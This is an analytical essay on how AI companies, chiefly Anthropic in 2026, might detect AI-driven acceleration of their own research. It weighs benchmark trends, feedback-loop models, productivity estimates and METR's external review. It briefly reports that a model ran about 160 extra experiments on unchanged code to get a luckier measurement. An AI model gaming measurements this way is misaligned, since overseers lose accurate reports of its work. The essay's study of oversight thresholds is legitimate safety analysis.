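A policy can add its own delay. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the faster pace to last "for several months", and the added delay depends on when those months start. Suppose the company needs ten months of data to establish that the pace is faster, and the policy requires the faster pace to last six months. If those six months can fall within the ten, the requirement adds no delay. If they start only after the company has established the faster pace, the total wait is 16 months.

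"Sustained" can also mean that the pace stayed high throughout, which is much harder to show than a high average. The worked example has only four models in six months, and the margin of error on their slope is nearly 11 points a year in either direction, so it would be impossible to tell from them whether progress slowed in the second half. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by not specifying a duration.

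People then have to do the analysis, and METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, according to Lorica. If the pace of research had doubled, those 11 weeks would produce as much progress as about five months did before. A finding that just misses one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports may also have to wait months for the next.

### What happens in the meantime

If the pace stays at 2x, progress during the eighteen-month delay will equal three years of progress at the earlier pace. That is 45 points on the example's index, more than twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

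If a company sets its threshold at 2x, more progress can happen before it confirms a small overshoot than before it confirms a large one. Confirming a pace of 3x takes six months, in which research advances as far as it previously did in a year and a half. Confirming 2.2x takes 18 months, enough time for more than three years of progress at the earlier pace.

All this assumes that the new pace is constant, which may be an odd thing to expect if AI is causing the acceleration. Cotra works out what a doubling due entirely to AI would require. Because progress also comes from more computing power, algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. And because easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, the help from AI has to keep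 growing just to hold the pace steady. Cotra puts the current speed-up of labour at perhaps 10 times, with great uncertainty. Progress therefore stays at exactly 2x only if AI's contribution grows by just the right amount, and otherwise the pace rises further or falls back.

Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find, and whether the pace rises depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, study the case in which AI does all of the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles once. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time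 than the one before, while at r = 0.8 it takes about 19% longer, so progress gradually slows.

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort had grown, which would put r above 1. They think that limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each generation of models will probably slow the process but not necessarily stop it.

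Today AI does only part of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cover this case as well. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's own improvement is enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

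The return to research resembles r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity, they use the historical link between computing power and the ECI, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

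Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained by Anthropic's models has actually raised its engineers' productivity by about 9%. The engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain in spring 2026, over a period in which the models had gained about 16 points, and sixteen successive gains of 9% compound to about fourfold. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make 9% too high. But they also expect the effect of each point to be growing, so the current effect could be higher than the 9% average, which covers more than a year.

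Replacing one input with another published estimate reverses the conclusion that the loop is still too weak. The threefold yearly gain in algorithms covers only the first stage of training, and the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold for the whole process. Putting the tenfold estimate into the condition, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7% per point, which 9% would exceed.

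Even a doubled pace would not show that the loop had become self-sustaining. In the same model, a loop at 9% is not self-sustaining, but it would eventually more than double the rate of algorithmic progress if it kept that strength while staff and computing power went on growing as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. Its reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, is the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. More money and chips can make progress fast while the number is below 1, and progress can still look ordinary after the number passes 1 because growth is very slow at first. Burtsev concludes that the slope of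 a benchmark trend cannot by itself show whether a company is above or below 1.

The model also limits how fast the feedback can run, because an improvement has to go into a new AI model before it can help with research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress doubles every ten months at the fastest. With a three-month cycle, it can double every five months. Shorter cycles also give analysts more data, but halving the time between models shortens the wait for confirmation by only about a fifth, while it lets the feedback run up to twice as fast.

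### One jump or a loop

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's findings into its own model of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

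In Globaia's account of the model's results, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier pace if the speed-up was a single jump and the pace now holds. If each gain speeds up the next, 2027 will bring four to five years of progress at that earlier pace. Both readings fit METR's data.

The forecasts also depend on the pace at earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI would become a better research workforce than the best human researchers working without AI. Their median date was February 2027 when they required the model only to match a 1.7x speed-up in November. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May moved the date later, because the pace then grew more slowly between the two dates than in a typical run of the model. Predicting the next year therefore requires measuring the pace at two dates, and each measurement takes months.

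Some of the evidence favours a jump. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's models separately and found that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both trends were approximately straight before and after the change, whereas a strong feedback loop should make them curve upwards. However, the data after Anthropic's change are sparse, so a gentle curve would be hard to see. dprkay found that METR's chart also fits a jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one.

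A strong loop would be detectable fairly soon. Suppose the pace in the worked example starts the year at 2x and rises by a constant percentage each month, so that the year brings as much progress as four and a half earlier years. That figure is the middle of the model's range.

| Months elapsed | Points gained at a steady 2x | Points gained with the loop | Pace reached with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
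| 2 | 5 | 6 | 2.5x |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 3.2x |
| 6 | 15 | 22 | 4.1x |
| 12 | 30 | 68 | 8.5x |

After four months the two paths are 3 points apart, which a scatter of 2 points can easily hide. After six months they are 7 points apart, and a single model's result would be strong evidence, but by then the pace has doubled again. A faster loop is easier to detect but leaves less time to confirm it.

### Whether a late confirmation is tolerable

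The case for tolerating delay is that feedback may be slow or may soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate puts the loop well short of sustaining itself. They also expect spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For instance, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Experiments also need chips, which AI researchers can't produce by writing code. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. It doesn't show that automated researchers could quickly build systems that outperform experts in every other field, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect. If all this is right, a company that confirms a doubling a year late has had one extra year's worth of progress without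 the planned precautions. That is a real drawback, but the company can still act, and conditions won't have changed drastically.

On the other side, METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, though Globaia notes that METR's view changed several times during the work and that METR may have missed some bottlenecks. The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. Lifland and colleagues infer that each successive ECI point has recently been adding more to research productivity. With the feedback loop in the table, a company that needs ten months to rule out 1.5x would get its answer after more than three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. The pace would by then be above 6x, so the answer would be correct but long out of date. Eth and Davidson think that, once AI can do all of the research, dramatically better systems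 might follow within months even on fixed hardware. A rule that needs six months of data could then miss most of the change.

The case for waiting depends on the feedback being weak, which the scores cannot yet establish. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past observations are noisy and that slight changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. The 9% and 15% in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues are close together compared with the uncertainty in either. The two possible errors also have unequal consequences. A company that wrongly assumes a fast loop takes precautions some months before it needs them, while one that wrongly assumes a slow loop may spend those months waiting for a tenth data point as the pace doubles again.

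## Telling AI-driven acceleration from other causes

Even if a company has waited long enough for its scores to show beyond doubt that the pace has doubled, it may not have crossed Anthropic's threshold. The policy also requires that the automation of research plausibly caused a substantial part of the change. Anthropic explains why in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model. It wants to catch a feedback loop in its early stages, and new staff, better tools or more chips could also trigger a threshold based only on the total pace.

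Anthropic uses the measured pace mainly to rule out a crossing. It argues that if progress hasn't sped up at all, AI can't have sped it up. This didn't quite follow under the April baseline, because AI could have been offsetting a slowdown from other causes, but the second baseline, added in July, fixed this problem.

It is less clear how strong the evidence about the cause has to be. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic quoted its policy as requiring that the reasons for the acceleration "likely relate to the automation of AI R&D", while the fuller definition requires only that this link be plausible. If plausibility is enough, a company whose pace has doubled has crossed the threshold unless it can explain the doubling some other way. If the link has to be likely, the company hasn't crossed the threshold until the evidence favours AI as the cause.

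### Rival causes of a bend

Anthropic has been adding chips and staff for years, so the trend already includes their usual growth. Chips and staff can change the trend only by growing faster than before, while other causes can do so without any change in either.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A larger training run | Records of the computing power used; a higher price for running the model; later models of the old size land on the old line |
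| More staff | Hiring records; the pace rises gradually as new people settle in |
| A human research advance | Dated notes and interviews showing that people had the idea and tested it without much AI help; a single jump that later models keep |
| Catching up with competitors | The company starts out behind, and its pace drops once it reaches the frontier |
| Training closer to the benchmarks | Large gains on familiar kinds of test and small ones on tests new to the developer |
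| Chance | The next few models land on the old line; the jump shrinks when analysts change the set of benchmarks |
| AI doing the research | The faster pace continues in models of every size without extra growth in chips or staff; records show AI doing the work; research slows down when people work without AI |

Most of the other possible causes produce a single jump or a temporary spurt, so a lasting faster pace is evidence against them, but it doesn't prove that AI is driving the research. Todd points out that models may be learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors. Scores on long tasks could then keep rising faster even if people did all the research.

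The causes can also overlap. If an AI system rewrites the training software so that it runs twice as fast, the same chips can support a training run twice as large. Someone tallying the causes would record the larger run as more computing power, although AI was responsible for it.

### The Mythos Preview determination

Anthropic had to distinguish between these causes in spring 2026, when it was assessing Mythos Preview. It gave staff an early version of the model on 24 February and published the system card on 7 April. With the new model, the slope of Anthropic's capability index increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic describes this ratio in one place as relatively stable when groups of benchmarks or models were removed, but acknowledges in its conclusion that the size of the change varied significantly under such tests. It was more confident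 that the slope had increased than it was about the size of the increase, and it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence was that it could trace the gains it had identified to particular advances by human researchers, who confirmed in interviews that they had made those advances without significant help from the models of the time. This is also the evidence outsiders are least able to check, because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it did give external reviewers more information.

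Anthropic also argued that it could learn little about Mythos Preview itself from the bend. The slope leading up to a model reflects the work that went into building it, and any AI help with that work came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own contribution would show up only in its successors. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, objects that this should make Anthropic more worried, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

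Anthropic had also followed up reports from several employees, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were all real, but smaller than they had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and in other cases the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias. Checking only the impressive claims can only shrink them, and it won't find contributions that nobody noticed.

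The most important factor was a judgment about the model's ability. Anthropic's staff had used the model every day, and it did not seem close to replacing their researchers, especially the senior ones. In one example, it finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on unchanged code, to get a better measurement by chance. But Anthropic could no longer support this judgment with its automated research tests, because the model had beaten the human thresholds on them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. In an outside group's test, the model rediscovered four of five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 had rediscovered two.

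A model could speed up research dramatically without being able to replace researchers, if it were extremely good at a few important tasks. Anthropic considered this unlikely and thought its staff would notice. It held its overall conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### What the next models showed

Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the system card, was only 1.0 point above it, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend. If AI had been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, both models should have benefited.

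The result also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's own explanation. A human research advance should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless it worked only in larger models or came too late. A cause specific to Mythos Preview, most obviously its size, fits better. Mowshowitz reads the result this way in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and adds that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual before evaluating Mythos Preview. Todd infers from the model's price, about five times higher, that it may be about five times as large. He thinks the most plausible explanations are an unusually large training run or a fluke combined with catching up, though he doesn't rule out AI.

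Opus 4.7 could not be used to measure Mythos Preview's contribution, because people had done much of the work on Opus 4.7 before they had Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, six weeks later, was a somewhat better test, because Anthropic's staff had by then been using Mythos Preview for three months. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Opus 4.8 at 155.5. That works out to about 12 points a year, close to the earlier pace, but a gain of 1.4 points over six weeks is too small and noisy to establish a pace.

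Claude Mythos 5, the next model to advance Anthropic's frontier, followed in June. Anthropic reported that it was above the historical line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as a sign that progress was fast but not accelerating further. A single jump followed by a return to the old pace would produce the same pattern. Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling due to AI, this time based partly on unpublished internal measures.

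### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company can also start from productivity rather than the trend, by estimating how much AI speeds up its researchers and then calculating how much that should speed up progress. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, using the fourfold productivity gain that its technical staff had reported. It calculated that a gain of that size would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and estimated that doubling the pace would require about a fortyfold gain.

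Redwood Research disputes both steps. It makes the first precise with a measure called serial labour acceleration. At 4x, the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give up AI entirely and have employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An employee whose current tasks would take four times as long without AI may gain much less than 4x on this measure, because people take on tasks that suit the tools and would have done something else without them.

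For the second step, Redwood Research uses this formula:

pace of algorithmic research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. If researchers become four times as fast but have no more chips for their experiments, that pace rises by 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress in this estimate. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, researchers would have to become about 5.3 times as fast.

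The main objection is that the exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour as well, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Labour speedup | Progress if the labour exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 2.83x | 1.24x | 1.51x | 1.71x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |
| Speedup needed to double progress | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

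Anthropic's figure of 40x would correspond to a labour exponent of about 0.25, if Anthropic's unpublished calculation has the same form. Redwood Research is very sceptical of a figure that high and thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. The formula also assumes that speed can always partly make up for a shortage of chips, but working faster doesn't help researchers who can do nothing useful until an experiment finishes. The formula gives the pace only at the moment of the speedup, before ideas become harder to find.

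The fourfold productivity gain is also doubtful. Anthropic later said that it came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and warned against relying on quick answers to such a question. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

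Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the labour speedup is about 1.55x. Under its formula, this makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast, the same figure Todd gives for a speedup of 1.6x. So Redwood Research's numbers support Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, even though Redwood Research thinks the productivity figure is too high and the conversion too pessimistic.

### Eight times as much code

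Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by using data on code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become to produce that increase. He calls this productivity gain researcher uplift, which means the same as serial labour acceleration.

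The simplest version of the argument assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the other half. Eight times the code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x, using a formula of the same form as Redwood Research's.

The estimated uplift depends very little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to the other work and spend just 17% of it coding. AI must then have made coding 23 times as fast per hour to produce that much code, and the uplift is 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, they spend 83% of their time coding, which has to be only 4.8 times as fast per hour, and the uplift is 2.91x. When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, the range fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x. His central estimate is about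 2.5x.

These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is the weakest part of the argument. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, roughly the middle of that range, lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. AI also makes it easy to write code that is barely worth having. Kwa mentions a web page that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. People may also be writing more code because it has become more fun.

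Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. In the simplest version of the argument, that gives an uplift of 1.6x, almost the same as Redwood Research's guess. Anthropic also writes code for the products it sells, which doesn't necessarily advance its research. But Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding, and if that is wrong, his estimate is too low. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x.

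Kwa converts an uplift of 2.83x into a 1.77x research speedup, and estimates that research would double in speed at an uplift of about 3.5x. But he uses only the first half of Redwood Research's calculation. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress in overall capabilities, including the third of that progress that comes from larger training runs. Counting that third lowers the speedup from 1.77x to about 1.5x and raises the uplift needed for a doubling to 5.3x. So even if Kwa is right about the code, Anthropic was probably still below its threshold in the second quarter of 2026.

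### How soon a company can know the cause

A company can quickly check whether its staff or computing use has grown unusually fast, and it can compare its scores with competitors' on the day a model is finished. Any acceleration these checks don't explain comes from some combination of human ideas, AI research and luck, which are much harder to separate. It takes months to find out whether the next models stay above the old line. Interviews are faster, but Anthropic's experience with the early claims suggests that people can misjudge AI's contribution in the first few weeks.

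Access to internal data helps, though it doesn't make the answer quick or certain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded on 5 November that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's speedup. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't check the conclusion properly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July, had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

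The cause of an acceleration would be easy to identify if AI did almost none of the research or almost all of it. It is hardest to identify when people and AI systems work on the same ideas and an advance may depend on both. A doubling of the pace is likely to happen while the work is shared in this way. A company that needs only a plausible cause can name one much sooner, but it risks crediting AI with progress that came from a larger training run.

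The most direct test would be for the company to withhold AI from some of its researchers, chosen at random, and compare their output with everyone else's. This wouldn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which can be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on individual tasks, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

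A small ablation, in which a tenth of the researchers work without AI for a month, would reduce research output only slightly. If AI makes them four times as fast, they would lose three quarters of their output, and the company would lose 7.5% of its research output for the month, or a little over two days' work. At a speedup of 1.55x, it would lose about one day's work. Finding willing participants would be harder. Kwa notes that developers now prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not repeat its trial.

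Researchers who have organised their work around AI would be unusually slow in their first weeks without it, so a short trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI. But they would still be using software that AI had helped their colleagues build, which would make the benefit look smaller. The company would have to let people choose their own tasks and then judge the value of the results, because making them repeat their earlier tasks would measure the wrong thing. Research output also varies so much from person to person that a month with a few dozen people might not be enough to measure the effect.

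Even a perfect ablation of this kind would measure only the labour speedup. If that were 4x, overall progress could be from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, depending on the exponent. The company could narrow that range by also varying how many chips each team gets for experiments. To measure the effect on overall progress directly, it would have to build a generation of models without AI help, alongside the usual one and with the same computing power. That would take months and a large share of its chips, and comparing one pair of models would still give a noisy result.

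## What happened at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's progress in 2026 is the best-documented case for testing the hindsight argument. METR studied the company from the inside that autumn and dated the start of its faster progress to October 2025. Everything Anthropic published in 2026 about its own pace therefore came after the change had begun. One can work out roughly what the scores could have shown by each date and, from August on, some of what the company believed privately.

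### Sixteen answers in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, about four months into the faster period. The company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main reason was that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the automated tests could no longer settle that question because the model scored too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

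METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this argument's conclusion. The key question for employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

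Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought that selective follow-ups could push answers down, though the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure. The survey's title named the threshold, and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their answers would help rule it in or out.

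The survey also asked the wrong question, which better methods would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. The survey asked about a level of capability, but the policy that Anthropic adopted that same month already defined its threshold as a rate.

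METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shown METR results from its capability index and from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR considered these meaningful evidence of low risk, but not enough without the outside evidence. It recommended that Anthropic also report measures likely to change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on research.

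Anthropic probably could not have detected the change from its scores in February. In the worked example above, it takes six months to show that the pace has changed, even when it has doubled. METR began an outside review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April. The review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's staff had by then been using for two months.

### The system cards from June to October

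In its 9 June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below the company's human engineers and that its research abilities were on the expected trend. METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

The same card described a precaution against acceleration outside Anthropic. Anthropic added filters to Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, to stop customers from using it to develop competing frontier models. For example, if someone asked for help with a system for training such a model, an older Claude model would answer instead. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development overall but was uncertain how serious the risk was. It added the filters without first confirming that anyone's progress had doubled.

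Around the same time, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the eightfold increase in code per engineer that Kwa analysed in July. The company said this figure almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain but was still a sign of acceleration.

On 24 July, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. It considered Opus 5 about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

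According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in its autumn card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models. METR's figure of 1.9x followed in November. The first figure was a minimum, and the step from 1.7x to 1.9x came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the three figures don't show that the pace rose from 1.5x to 1.9x in six weeks.

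### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to the company's production software.

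Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had published a lot of information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

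Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

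Anthropic's best guess was below two, and it leaned towards a lower figure, so the public wording "not yet" was not false. But readers could not tell from it whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, which would warrant very different levels of concern.

No realistic amount of data could have shown whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the worked example, the difference between 1.97x and 2x is 0.45 index points a year, and an analyst would need 33 models released over more than five years to detect it. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, the estimate and its margin of error are informative, but a yes-or-no answer is little better than chance.

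METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, meant to come while the risk is still low. The low risk in July therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was below the threshold, though it does mean that missing a crossing that month would have done little immediate harm.

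### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. METR was in the middle of its investigation at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). According to Brinsa, Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

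In October, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. The company was willing to host outside evaluators, but it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

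Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Less than three months earlier, it had said "not yet". Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, so a prospectus is an unusual place to look for a safety finding. Still, the public learned from the statement how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, which the August report had not disclosed.

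### METR's eleven weeks inside

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. The access included measurements from different stages of training and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

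METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. But it learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Public indices leave out unreleased models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

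Those redactions are the main weakness of the public document. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material, but most of its best evidence is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

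Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defence of the redactions is reasonable for a description of a training method, but less persuasive for a bare multiplier, since Anthropic itself published several multipliers that autumn.

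### How firm the doubling is

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team held this view. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

This judgment drew partly on the redacted evidence. The public part rests mainly on the AECI, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. The scores alone therefore can't establish a doubling, or even rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

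When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison could be misleading and 1.9x could be closer to the truth.

Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but METR judged only that they made a lasting change more plausible. Some of the unreleased models may be versions of public ones, as dprkay suggested. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster.

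The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. Much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try next, and METR was uncertain how far the gains extended to that.

### How much of it was AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but described this figure as substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which rules out the rival explanation that had looked strongest for Mythos Preview. For late 2025, though, it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part.

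Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that this is close to her own estimate of 10 times, though both figures are so loose that the agreement may be a coincidence.

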